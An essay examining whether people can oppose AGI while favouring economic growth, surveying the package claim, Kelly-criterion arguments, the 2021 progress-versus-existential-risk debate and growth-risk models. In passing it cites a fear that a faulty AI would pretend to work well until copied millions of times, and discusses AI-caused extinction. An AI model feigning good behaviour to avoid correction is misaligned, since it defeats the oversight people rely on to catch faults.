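# Can Progress Be Separated from AGI? Growth, Selective Technology and Existential Risk

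## What does it mean to treat progress as one package?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Several companies are trying to build it, and some people want governments to delay or ban it. Many of those people also say they favour economic growth and almost every other technology. Critics reply with the package claim, which is that progress can't be separated in this way and a society must accept or reject it as a whole.

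In its simplest form, the dispute is between someone who wants cheap energy, new medicines and more housing without AGI, and someone who thinks that is impossible. The second person argues that whatever stops AGI will sooner or later stop the other three too.

In *Are you anti-technology?*, a companion page to their 2025 book against building AI smarter than humans, Yudkowsky and Soares list technologies they publicly champion. These include nuclear energy, human intelligence augmentation and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or a drug. They even applaud the burning of coal that industrialised London, though it gave bystanders lung cancer. They make an exception for AI because it puts the whole human species at risk, and they think the field is far too immature to offer good odds.

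Barnett (2026), in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, grants that AI is technically one technology among many. But he argues that treating it as an exception will become less credible as AI accounts for more of economic growth, until stopping AI amounts to stopping technology. He also doubts that the danger is new in kind, since farming destroyed the world hunter-gatherers knew. The first argument, the package claim, is about whether anyone can make an exception for AGI at all, and the second is about whether AGI deserves one.

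### Growth, AGI and existential risk

Growth here means a sustained rise in output per person. Over the long run, it comes mainly from new ideas and new technology. Because growth compounds, small differences in the yearly rate become large over time. At a yearly rate *g*, output per person after *t* years is (1 + *g*)^*t* times what it was at the start. Over a century, it multiplies by about 4.4 at 1.5% a year and by about 7.2 at 2%.

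The growth increases discussed in the AGI debate are much larger than half a percentage point. According to Barnett, simple growth models predict that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise growth rates tenfold or more. A tenfold rise from 2% to 20% a year would cut the time an economy takes to double from about 35 years to under four.

Definitions of AGI differ, partly over whether the system must already have its skills or only be able to learn them. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) defines AGI as a system that can rapidly learn to match or beat an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks, and a superintelligence as one that can learn to do far better. Nielsen leaves out tasks such as noughts and crosses, which people already play about as well as anyone could. Narrow AI, by contrast, serves one task or field, such as forecasting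 the weather or predicting the shapes of proteins. Today's chatbots don't fit well in either category. They are much broader than a weather model, and people disagree about how far they are from AGI.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that never ended might count, but a war that killed a billion people would not if the survivors recovered. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, traces it to transhumanism, the movement to carry humans beyond their biological limits, and reads the "potential" in the definition as the potential to become posthuman. Many people who use the term today mean only that everyone might die.

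### Two communities with a shared history

The people who argue most carefully about the package claim come from two overlapping circles, and both think well of technology.

One is the progress community, which took its early name, progress studies, from *We need a new science of progress* (2019), an article by the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen. They defined progress as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries, and complained that no broad movement existed to understand those advances and speed them up. Jason Crawford, who founded The Roots of Progress, described what the movement wants in an exchange with the magazine editor Clara Collier, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024). His list includes more housing, faster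 permits, approval of new nuclear plants, an easier path for new medicines and more immigration of talented people. These aims come from a worry that progress has slowed over the last fifty years or so, and that it is fragile and will die out if nobody works to sustain it.

The other circle puts existential risk first. Many of its members belong to effective altruism (the "EA" of that title), a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. One argument for their priority comes from Bostrom. According to a critic's summary in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, Bostrom thinks preventing extinction is far more valuable than speeding up technology, which might at best save billions of lives. His reason is the size of the future at stake, which for him includes the settlement of space. Collier also puts existential risk first,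 but she does not consider herself a longtermist, someone who gives great weight to the far future. For her, it is enough that technologies of the next few decades could change the course of civilisation.

The two circles hardly disagree about the past. Both regard the Industrial Revolution and what followed as an enormous gain for human welfare. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who are about as worried about AI as anyone in print, say that industrialisation left the world better off. In a 2021 debate between the circles, Crawford compared humanity to people in a car, and in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* he took it as common ground that the trip is good and that faster is better as long as the car does not crash. Someone who thinks growth was always a mistake has a different disagreement, and the package claim does not threaten their position.

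The progress community also discusses danger. The programme for the Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2026* included a track on security and resilience, with talks on biodefence and AI safety. But the tendency to treat progress as one package appears there too. The institute reprints an account by an attendee of the first conference, held in 2024, who wrote that most of the people they met there were worried about AI but still supported it "out of some generic loyalty to Progress".

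### Five versions of the claim

That loyalty could rest on at least five quite different beliefs, and the debate is hard to follow partly because people switch between them in the middle of an argument.

In the logical version, anyone who favours technology must also favour AGI to be consistent. The reasoning is like that of a cook who concludes that a guest's praise was insincere because the guest left one dish untouched. This version is a claim about which opinions a person can hold together, so it doesn't depend on economics or engineering.

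The risk version is about growth as a whole. Some people think humanity grows safer as it grows richer, just as a family whose income rises buys smoke alarms and a car with airbags. Others point out that growth also brings new dangers, as when the same family buys a faster car. Nielsen leans towards the second view because a deeper understanding of the world gives individuals and small groups more power to do harm as well as good. On both views, the overall speed of progress matters more for survival than the choice of particular technologies.

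According to the technical version, technologies have common foundations, so a society cannot develop the good ones without also becoming able to develop the bad ones. Students who learn how fertiliser works, for example, also learn something about explosives. This is usually called dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or equipment serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The mathematician John von Neumann gave the idea its best-known form in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes at length, writing that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".

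The economic version holds that growth will depend on AGI even if the technologies are separable. When a town's mill closes, the bakery still has its ovens, but its customers have lost the wages they used to buy bread. Barnett compares AGI to electricity in 1880, which was one technology among many but whose absence would have held back most of the others.

Finally, the political version is that restrictions on one technology spread to others. For example, a school bans one dangerous toy after an accident, and within a year its nervous teachers have also banned skipping ropes. Collier, who works among AI safety researchers, thinks that reasonable fears of nuclear weapons and fallout fed the overregulation of American nuclear power, and that people who warn about AI could easily cause a similar mistake. Some writers go further and argue that politics can speed up or slow down progress only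 as a whole.

Each version can be false while another is true. Even if the guest can consistently refuse one dish, which makes the logical version false, legislators trying to restrict AGI might write laws that also restrict medical software and factory robots, which would make the political version true. If engineers can build excellent protein models and fusion reactors without getting closer to AGI, the technical version is false, at least for those fields, but AGI might still produce nine-tenths of all growth in 2050. Or AGI might add little to growth, while the chips and methods that ordinary computing needs make AGI possible anyway.

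Actual positions in the debate are mixtures of this kind. Barnett concedes that AI is "technically just one technology", but this doesn't weaken his case, which is economic. Crawford denies that there is "a single dial of progress" and thinks that society can and should steer which technologies people create. But he also thinks that unless someone works out the details for a specific field, the wish to steer it quickly turns into general calls to slow or halt it, and he sees this happening in AI. He therefore rejects the sweeping form of the technical version but keeps a good part of the political one. Opponents don't need to convince him that AGI is separable in principle, because he already believes it.

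The versions also call for different evidence. Careful argument can largely settle the logical version without empirical evidence. The risk version needs models of how wealth and danger grow together, and the technical version needs the history of particular inventions. The economic version depends on where future growth will come from, which is partly a forecast, and the political version depends on what regulators and voters have done in the past.

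### Slowing AGI, forbidding it and stopping all AI

What the package claim threatens also depends on what opponents of AGI want. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing factions, though public argument tends to sort people into those for and against AI. People confuse three demands in particular.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow AGI so that it arrives later than it otherwise would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues for improving the capabilities of AI models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, and expects that progress "will still seem fast". He also repeats his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His call for a slowdown fits his view, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that AI is not a throw of dice with fixed odds and that the size of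 the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that several other AI executives have voiced support for a coordinated slowdown, while some resent the suggestion that their companies cannot ensure safety on their own.

A pause also belongs here if it has an end date. In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for a six-month pause on advanced AI research. The letter had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

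The Future of Life Institute's later Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The proposed prohibition has no end date. It covers superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes as AI vastly more capable than humans, so it excludes AGI at a merely human level. Someone who expects AGI to turn itself into superintelligence within months would presumably want to forbid both. The prohibition also excludes narrow AI, and the institute has since published a declaration in favour of "trustworthy AI"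 that amplifies human potential.

Slowing AGI differs greatly from forbidding it, even if the economic version is entirely right. If growth rises from 2% to 20% on the day AGI arrives, the tenfold increase Barnett proposes, a one-year delay leaves the world about 15% poorer at any later date than it would have been. A twenty-year ban leaves output at about one twenty-sixth of what it would have been.

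Stopping all AI would also take away the weather and protein models. Some opposition to AI does point toward stopping all of it, because it rests on complaints that apply to ordinary systems, such as their use of energy and water, their unreliability or their effect on artists. *Conflicted on AI Politics* expresses serious worries about AI but finds none of these complaints convincing. Outsiders can easily confuse this broad opposition with opposition to superintelligence alone. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes their proposal as "a complete ban on research into a general purpose technology" that already improves health and productivity. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a measure against superintelligence that most people would scarcely notice in their daily lives.

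Carelessness explains only part of the confusion, because enforcing a limit on one technology can also restrict others. In the comments under Barnett's essay, one reader argued that if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving in 2027, growth would still climb comfortably above 5% a year as firms adapted existing AI to robots. Barnett was very sceptical, and replied that they might mean different things by a pause. Most advocates, as he understands them, would limit the supply of the specialised chips that AI companies use. Robot makers also need those chips, both to train their machines and to run the simulations that produce much of the training data. A limit aimed at AGI would therefore slow robotics too, though less directly and less severely.

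## Does opposing AGI commit someone to opposing growth?

A limit on chips might slow robotics whatever its supporters intend, but the logical version of the package claim is only about whether their opinions are consistent. Praising vaccines, power stations and the Industrial Revolution while opposing AGI is unusual and doesn't match any familiar ideology.

### The consistency argument

People who hold this combination of views can defend it with four premises:

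1. Most new technologies have done much more good than harm, and so has the growth they produced.
2. When those technologies did harm, enough people survived to repair the damage or to stop using the technology.
3. AGI might kill everyone, or leave people permanently unable to correct the mistake.
4. A chance of losing everything calls for a stricter standard than a chance of losing something that people can rebuild.

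Someone who believes all four can favour growth and oppose AGI, because a belief about most technologies leaves room for exceptions. Similarly, a doctor who regularly prescribes drugs can refuse to give thalidomide to a pregnant patient without opposing medicine.

Critics can still reject the premise that AGI might kill everyone, and many do. If these critics are right, people who oppose AGI because of that risk are wrong about AI, but they can still support growth without contradicting themselves. Similarly, someone who refuses to board a safe plane because they wrongly think its wing is cracked is not opposing aviation.

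Anyone who relies on the premise about repair is judging harm from the standpoint of humanity, not of each victim, because "repair" here is something that survivors do for society as a whole. In *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, lists inventions that went badly, among them leaded petrol, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and thalidomide for morning sickness. He thinks society mostly recovered from all of them, but the children whom thalidomide injured did not.

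Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept that standpoint when they applaud the coal that industrialised London. In *Are you anti-technology?*, they also champion cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. They think people should be free to decide whether to use a mad invention if it endangers only customers who understand the risks. But consent can't be their only test, because the Londoners who breathed the coal smoke had never agreed to it.

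They treat AI differently because of its "scope". They distinguish gambling with your own life from gambling with the lives of your customers, of bystanders, or of the whole human species. This is a persuasive answer to the charge that they hate technology, partly because some of the positions they list are unpopular with the readers they expected. We learn less from it about everyone else who opposes AGI.

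### Is "technology" a useful category?

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued in 2023 that the charge of inconsistency rests on a category too broad to be useful. She called the mistake a "bucket error", a term she took from Anna Salamon. In Salamon's example, someone tells a little girl who wants to be a writer that she has misspelled a word. The girl bursts into tears and denies it because she has put "being a writer" and "being good at spelling" into one mental bucket. She had no need to deny it, since writers can misspell words.

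Elmore thinks people group very different things together as "technology". Ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses have little in common beyond the practical use of knowledge. She criticises both people who treat all technology as good and people who treat it all as bad. She notes that enthusiasts tend to leave out weapons, although governments have restricted nuclear and chemical weapons without obviously holding the world back. AI might fit the label "weapon" or "alien mind" as well as it fits "technology". Since each label suggests a different forecast, she would rather reason about AI directly.

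One of her readers agreed with most of this but defended "technological progress is good" as a general rule. The reader compared it to "lying is bad", which is useful even though some lies are justified, and thought it could serve as a default that strong evidence can override. The reader also thought that many people are too gloomy about new technologies while happily using those of the previous decade, so a default in technology's favour would correct a common bias.

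The rule is sensible, but it is a weak argument against opposing AGI. Suppose that one major technology in a thousand is catastrophic, and that we find evidence 100 times more likely to appear if AGI is catastrophic than if it is safe. The odds of catastrophe then rise from 1 to 999 to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. AGI would still probably turn out well, as the rule presumes, but hardly anyone would board an aeroplane with a 9% chance of crashing. The reader who defended the rule held a similar view. They expected AI to be good, and possibly the best technology ever, but thought the existential risk was far too high and supported careful regulation.

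Another reader thought Elmore had the method backwards. Estimates become more reliable with more examples, the reader argued, and nobody has an AGI to test. Comparing AGI with self-replicating bioweapons assumes from the start that AGI is dangerous. The reader held that the only fair reference class (the past cases used to forecast a new one) for an untested technology is technology as a whole, which has a good record.

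Suppose a historian counts a thousand inventions, none of which ended humanity. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives a 1 in 1,002 chance that the next invention will. That estimate is reliable only if the next invention resembles the other thousand. A larger sample reduces chance error, but it doesn't help if the new case differs in a way that affects the risk. A life insurer with records of a million customers still asks a new applicant whether they smoke. People already know one relevant fact about AGI before anyone has built it, which is that by definition it could do the intellectual work humans have so far used to keep their inventions under control. The record is also biased, as Elmore noticed, because no historian would be around to count an invention that had destroyed humanity.

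The same reader compared building AGI to having a bone marrow transplant, which in some cases kills two patients in three but is worth having when the alternative is certain death. The comparison works for a person who is dying now and whom AGI might save, but less well for humanity, which is not dying and can wait while researchers make AGI safer.

Alexander defends reasoning from the details of a case with a deliberately extreme example. If Osama bin Laden opened a supervirus laboratory and argued that exaggerated fears of progress have usually done more harm than progress, people could fairly answer that he is Osama bin Laden and that this is a supervirus. But Alexander also worries that the opponents of every technology may have had some story about why the one they opposed was a special case. Technology's good general record should make people suspicious of such stories, including the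 one about AGI, even if it can't refute them.

### Betting everything

Alexander was answering Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had compared opponents of AI with the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s. Aaronson wrote that those activists were certain they were saving the world, but in fact increased its dependence on fossil fuels. Alexander agreed about nuclear power, and saw the same pattern in restrictions on housing and in ethics reviews that delay medical research. He wanted a principle that would support nuclear power but still count against AI, and found one in the Kelly criterion, a rule from finance for deciding how much to stake on a favourable bet.

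In his example, a slightly psychic gambler has $1,000 and guesses coin flips correctly 75% of the time. A correct guess doubles the stake and a wrong one loses it. Each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, so the gambler maximises average winnings by staking everything on every flip. After five flips, the average is about $7,600, but the gambler has a 76% chance of having nothing. After fifty flips, the chance of having any money left is about 1 in 1.8 million, and the enormous average comes entirely from that case.

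A gambler who follows the Kelly criterion instead chooses the fraction of their money, *f*, that makes it grow fastest over many bets. For a double-or-nothing bet with probability *p* of winning, the growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is

*G*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*),

and it is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. At 75%, the gambler should stake half, and the money will typically grow by about 14% a flip. As *f* approaches 1, the second term falls without limit, so a Kelly gambler never stakes everything on a bet that could lose.

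Much better odds don't change this. If the gambler wins 90% of the time, every dollar staked returns $1.80 on average. But a gambler who stakes everything ten times in a row survives with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The survivors have 1,024 times what they started with, which pulls the average up to 357 times, though almost two gamblers in three have lost everything. The Kelly stake at these odds is 80% of the gambler's current money. A gambler who stakes that share each time and wins nine of ten bets finishes with about 40 times the original money.

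Alexander argues that most technologies risk only part of what humanity has. If people try ten things like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, a handful of people will probably die in accidents and everyone else will live in safety and abundance. If people try ten things like AI at the same odds, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance of abundance, and otherwise everyone dies. On this view, wanting growth is a reason to oppose AGI, because growth comes from making many good bets, which is impossible after extinction.

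His readers found several weak points in the argument. One is that the Kelly criterion maximises expected value only for a gambler who values money logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same amount. If two million dollars were always twice as good as one million, the gambler should stake everything. Most people think a chance of abundance isn't worth risking extinction, but they therefore bring that judgement to the calculation and can't derive it from the mathematics.

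The compounding also depends on repeated bets. Someone who stakes everything only once at 90% odds has a 90% chance of surviving. So anyone who cites the 35% figure against AGI needs to say what the other nine gambles are, which Alexander doesn't do. They might be successive generations of AI or other technologies just as dangerous, but there would be none if a single success made the world permanently safe.

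The argument also depends on the size of the risk. Alexander concedes that every technology has some chance of destroying the world, and he puts the chance that the first vaccination would create a pathogen able to kill everybody at 0.000000001%. A person who applied the Kelly rule literally would have refused even that vaccination. Ten gambles with a 1 in 1,000 risk each leave a 99% chance of survival, which many people would accept in return for great wealth and long lives. The argument therefore needs a threshold for acceptable risk, which the Kelly criterion doesn't supply. Alexander doesn't want AI banned for ever and finds the thought of a world that never tries to build it "pretty depressing".

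Some readers thought the Kelly criterion supports AI research. They pointed out that chess programs, chatbots and image generators were separate small bets, and that a Kelly gambler who keeps winning should bet more. This is a good reason not to oppose all AI. Whether it also applies to AGI depends on how much people can learn about later bets from the earlier successes. People learn from the crash of a bad aeroplane, but Alexander fears that a faulty AI would pretend to work well until there were millions of copies.

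### The 2021 debate

Crawford's *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* opened the exchange between the progress community and people who put existential risk first. He asked the existential-risk side how it weighs costs against benefits, whether it presumes that technology is good or bad, what moral and social progress would look like, and what it thinks of the many people who don't value progress or actively oppose it. He pictured humanity in a car, with his own side afraid that the car was slowing down, the other side afraid that nobody had a firm enough grip on the steering wheel, and some of the passengers shouting to turn around.

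He believed that technological progress is good by default and that people should deal with specific risks as they find them. He even accepted short moratoriums in particular fields, which he said had already happened once or twice in genetics. But he suspected that the other side had reversed the default and opposed every technology until someone proved it safe.

A few days earlier, Max Daniel (2021), in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, had described the two communities as probably closer to each other than to any other popular worldview. He wrote that his own side would list the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb alongside the Industrial Revolution among history's most consequential developments. Crawford thought this a fair description, but he also wrote, in *All of jasoncrawford's Comments + Replies*, that he seemed to hear "a kind of generalized fear of progress" from people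 worried about existential risk.

Crawford had supposed that many on the other side thought his movement was damaging the world. The reply was that they feared progress only in a few areas, such as AGI and certain kinds of biology. An AI alignment researcher, whose field tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, told him that people like themselves might call progress in AGI harmful, but not progress more broadly. The researcher said that they mostly considered his movement fine and not very important.

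Another participant argued that energy, agriculture and most of medicine have little effect on the chance of extinction, so people can judge them by their ordinary benefits. The participant treated research that could enable bioweapons differently, because known technology could not yet kill most of the world's population and a delay would give defences time to improve. The participant was more hesitant about AI, and said that people who worry about it disagree over whether the danger is growing or shrinking with time, and that most of them would rather fund safety research than a diffuse attempt to slow the field. So in 2021, some of the people who made an exception for AGI were not asking anyone to stop building it, whereas supporters of the later prohibition statement want much stronger restrictions.

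Bostrom had calculated that, for someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying technology by more than ten million years. Crawford asked whether, by the same logic, a reduction of 0.001% would justify a delay of 10,000 years. One participant said yes, in the abstract, but doubted anyone could identify so small a reduction in practice. Another rejected such extreme trades and pointed out that Bostrom does too. Crawford compared this reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward seems to justify any sacrifice.

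A person who would accept the 10,000-year delay can still sincerely call growth good without contradicting themselves, just as someone can sincerely like a painting and sell it for a penny. But their support for growth would hardly ever affect their choices, so Crawford had reason to wonder how much that support meant.

Part of the disagreement came from how far ahead people were looking. Daniel calculated that over 500 years, growth of 3% a year instead of 2% means about 21 doublings instead of 14, which leaves the world roughly a hundred times richer. But growth near present rates can't last. Ten thousand years of it would multiply the economy by 10^200, and the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. A delay of a few centuries therefore hardly matters in a future of billions of years. Crawford answered that he didn't trust anyone's ability to extrapolate that far, and that he cared more about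 living people than possible future ones. Both thought slower growth would be a loss, but they disagreed enormously about how large.

### Barnett's hunter-gatherers

Barnett's second argument challenges the premise that AGI differs in kind. He concedes that human extinction would be new, but argues that some peoples have already faced the end of their world. When farming spread, war, slavery and displacement wiped out whole hunter-gatherer cultures. Their members had no widespread idea of a common humanity that would carry on without them, so they saw the end of the tribe as the end of everything that mattered. People today don't regard farming as a catastrophe, because they know that the world was larger than those tribes. Barnett thinks most people in the future will be digital and will likewise see the human species as one small part of the world. He predicts that humans and AIs will live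 together peacefully, and says it would be a terrible tragedy if AIs turned violent.

The comparison depends on a moral premise, which Barnett states openly, that AI systems will be beings whose lives matter in the way that human lives do. A future without humans would continue the world as the farmers' future did only if that premise is true. After the hunter-gatherer cultures died out, there were still people to fall in love, make discoveries and be glad to be alive. If humanity died out and the machines it left behind felt nothing, there would be no one left to live such a life.

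Someone who accepts that AIs could matter morally might still doubt that the particular AIs that destroyed humanity would have lives worth celebrating. Progress can also harm people who never share in its benefits. Barnett is glad that his ancestors accepted the loss of their world in exchange for material progress, but many of the hunter-gatherers who lost everything left no descendants, and they had excellent reasons to resist. Someone can admit that farming turned out well for others and still not want to be in the position of those hunter-gatherers.

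But Barnett has found a weakness in the consistency argument. Its defenders accept that some Londoners got lung cancer because humanity as a whole gained, and he asks why they consider only humanity. They usually answer that they care about human beings, starting with those alive now and their children. Barnett thinks this will one day seem as arbitrary as caring only about one's own tribe. He may be right, but someone can hold the narrower view and approve of farming without contradiction.

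### What consistency demands

The logical version of the package claim therefore fails, because a person can oppose AGI and favour growth without contradiction. This would be true even if AGI were perfectly safe, so it is no evidence that AGI is dangerous. It is also no evidence that anyone could stop AGI without stopping other things.

People who support growth but make an exception for AGI have to apply the same standard to every technology. Collier and Crawford discuss a good way to check this. Collier says that people in technical AI safety sometimes ask whether their principles would have required them to delay the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. A rule to delay anything whose effects nobody can foresee would have stopped both. A rule to delay anything with a substantial chance of killing everyone would probably have stopped neither, but it would cover some research on making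 viruses more dangerous, and people who apply it to AGI should be willing to apply it there too. They should also be able to describe evidence that would persuade them to drop the exception, since otherwise it is no longer a judgement about risk.

If Barnett is right that AI will supply most future growth, then opposing AGI means giving up most future growth. An opponent of AGI can consistently believe that survival is worth that sacrifice, but can't also claim that the sacrifice is small.

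Crawford accepts that many people in effective altruism like technology, but he warned them in 2024 that they could still become "in practice and in effect, neo-Luddites" if they neglected what happens to their proposals in politics. *Conflicted on AI Politics* supports slowing AI but raises a similar worry about its own side. Some people who share that goal instinctively stress the drawbacks of any change, a habit the paper blames for great harm to housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The paper's views are consistent, but the allies who would help to slow AI might also help to block new power stations.

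## Does faster growth raise or lower existential risk?

When campaigners block power stations as well as AGI, they slow growth in general. If growth makes humanity safer, they raise the chance of extinction while trying to lower it. The risk version of the package claim therefore depends on whether growth makes humanity safer, and philosophers and economists have built several models to study this question.

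### Bostrom's argument for patience

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a calculation that seems to favor moving as fast as possible. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, we would lose more than 10^13 potential lives for every second we delayed settling the region. If the settlers were simulated minds running on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

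Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible across everyone who will ever live, should put safety far ahead of speed, even though these losses are appalling by that standard. In his calculation, lowering the risk by one percentage point justifies ten million years of delay because that is 1% of a future lasting a billion years, and galaxies last longer than that. Realistic delays are much shorter. Thirty years is about one part in 33 million of a billion years, so a total utilitarian should accept a thirty-year delay that lowers the risk by even that much.

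The argument shows that a total utilitarian should judge a delay almost entirely by its effect on risk. It doesn't show that delay is good, since the same reasoning would support hurrying if that lowered the risk.

The result changes if we count only people who are alive now or who will exist anyway. Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the roughly six billion people then living. He considered this a huge disaster, but one comparable to poverty or disease. Delay also matters more, because living people grow old and die while they wait. Some of them might survive to enjoy vastly longer and better lives, and Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. Even a small chance of so large a benefit gives them a reason to want advanced technology soon.

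### How growth could reduce risk

Bostrom didn't ask in that paper whether slower technology is safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that it often isn't. Existing technology may be dangerous, and further development can reduce the danger by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for more safety.

Their model starts with the hazard rate, *δ*, which is the chance of an existential catastrophe per year for a civilisation that has survived so far. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives cumulative risk:

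*X* = ∫ *δ*(*t*) d*t*

The probability of never having a catastrophe is *e*^(−*X*), where *X* is the hazard rate added up over all future time. If the hazard stayed at 0.1% a year forever, *X* would be infinite and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. A chance of long-term survival therefore requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough to keep *X* finite.

Suppose first that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Nuclear missiles, for example, are dangerous in every year that they stand ready, whether or not anyone invents anything new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. In the December 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it up by level of technology instead of by date:

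*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) ÷ (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

The term d*A*/d*t* is the speed of progress. If society advances twice as fast, it spends half as long at each level of technology, and the risk at that level halves. Faster progress may make next year more dangerous, because hazardous inventions arrive sooner, but in this model it can't increase the total risk. If progress stops permanently, a catastrophe eventually happens because the hazard never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

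So far, the model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safer. The economic part supplies one. An imaginary planner decides what share *x* of potential consumption people keep, and gives up the rest for safety. Consumption is *C* = *Ax*, and the hazard is

*δ* = *kA*^*α* *x*^*β*, with *β* > *α* > 0 and *β* > 1,

where *k* is a constant. New technology raises the hazard if *x* stays the same. But because *β* is larger than *α*, a society that held its consumption steady and spent all its gains on safety could lower it.

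As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, while the life they could lose becomes more valuable. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety at first, and the hazard rises. Safety spending later grows enough to bring the hazard down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve some economists find for pollution, which rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich.

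How fast the hazard falls depends on *γ* (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being has an upper limit however rich people become. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if *γ* is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence supports a value above 1.

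They simulated the model with *γ* at 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a present hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for about 25 more years and then declines, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. Gaining ten years of progress immediately would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This is a large benefit if the whole future is at stake, but it takes a full decade of progress to achieve. In this simulation, the long-run hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, so most of the danger lies more than a century away.

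Some technologies are dangerous mainly while people are developing them. A laboratory might release a virus during an experiment, or an AI might behave unexpectedly when its developers first switch it on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running the experiments faster changes when a catastrophe might happen but not how likely it is, and the only sure way to avoid an experiment's risk is never to run it. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, running them faster increases the total risk.

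When both kinds of risk are present, there can be a safest speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the 2025 version that this speed is "typically positive and may easily be high". The safest speed is above zero whenever there is any state risk.

The economic result also assumes a planner who weighs consumption against safety correctly for the whole world. Real governments compete with each other and may ignore dangers altogether. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that spending on existential safety is far too low even for people who care little about the distant future. They also deny making a case against regulation. In their model, growth reduces risk partly because richer societies regulate dangerous technology severely.

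### How much risk is haste worth?

A simple example shows what is at stake. Suppose that existing dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, have a 0.2% chance each year of destroying civilisation, and that this will continue for 50 years until better technology and institutions remove it. The chance of catastrophe is

1 − 0.998^50 ≈ 9.5%.

If faster progress makes the world safe in 25 years, the chance of existential catastrophe falls to 1 − 0.998^25, or about 4.9%. But if the faster route also requires a single dangerous step, such as switching on a new kind of machine, that route is safer than the slow one only if the step's risk is below about 4.9%.

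The largest one-off risk worth taking to speed up growth depends heavily on the existing annual risk of existential catastrophe, which nobody can measure. At the 0.1% a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present, avoiding 25 years of exposure justifies a one-off risk of up to about 2.5%. At 1% a year, the limit is about 22%, and at 0.02%, it is only 0.5%. Some people are much more willing than others to accept risks from new technology simply because they think the world is already very dangerous.

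The example can also have a safest speed if faster work is riskier. Suppose the work needed to reach safety adds 0.01 to cumulative risk when spread over 50 years, and that halving the time doubles this amount. Over 50 years, existing dangers contribute 0.10 and the work contributes 0.01. Over five years, existing dangers contribute 0.01 and the work contributes 0.10, so the total is 0.11 in both cases. The safest plan takes about 16 years and has a cumulative risk of about 0.063.

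### Jones's AI dilemma

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about technology in general. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, examines AI specifically, and asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes in his simplest model that AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* and has a yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone. Society can use it for *T* years and then stop, keeping the wealth it has gained. The planner chooses *T* to maximise

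*e*^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀*e*^(*gT*)),

which is the chance of survival multiplied by the well-being, *u*, that people get from their final consumption. The best time to stop is when

*u*(*c*) ÷ [*c* × *u*′(*c*)] = *g* ÷ *δ*.

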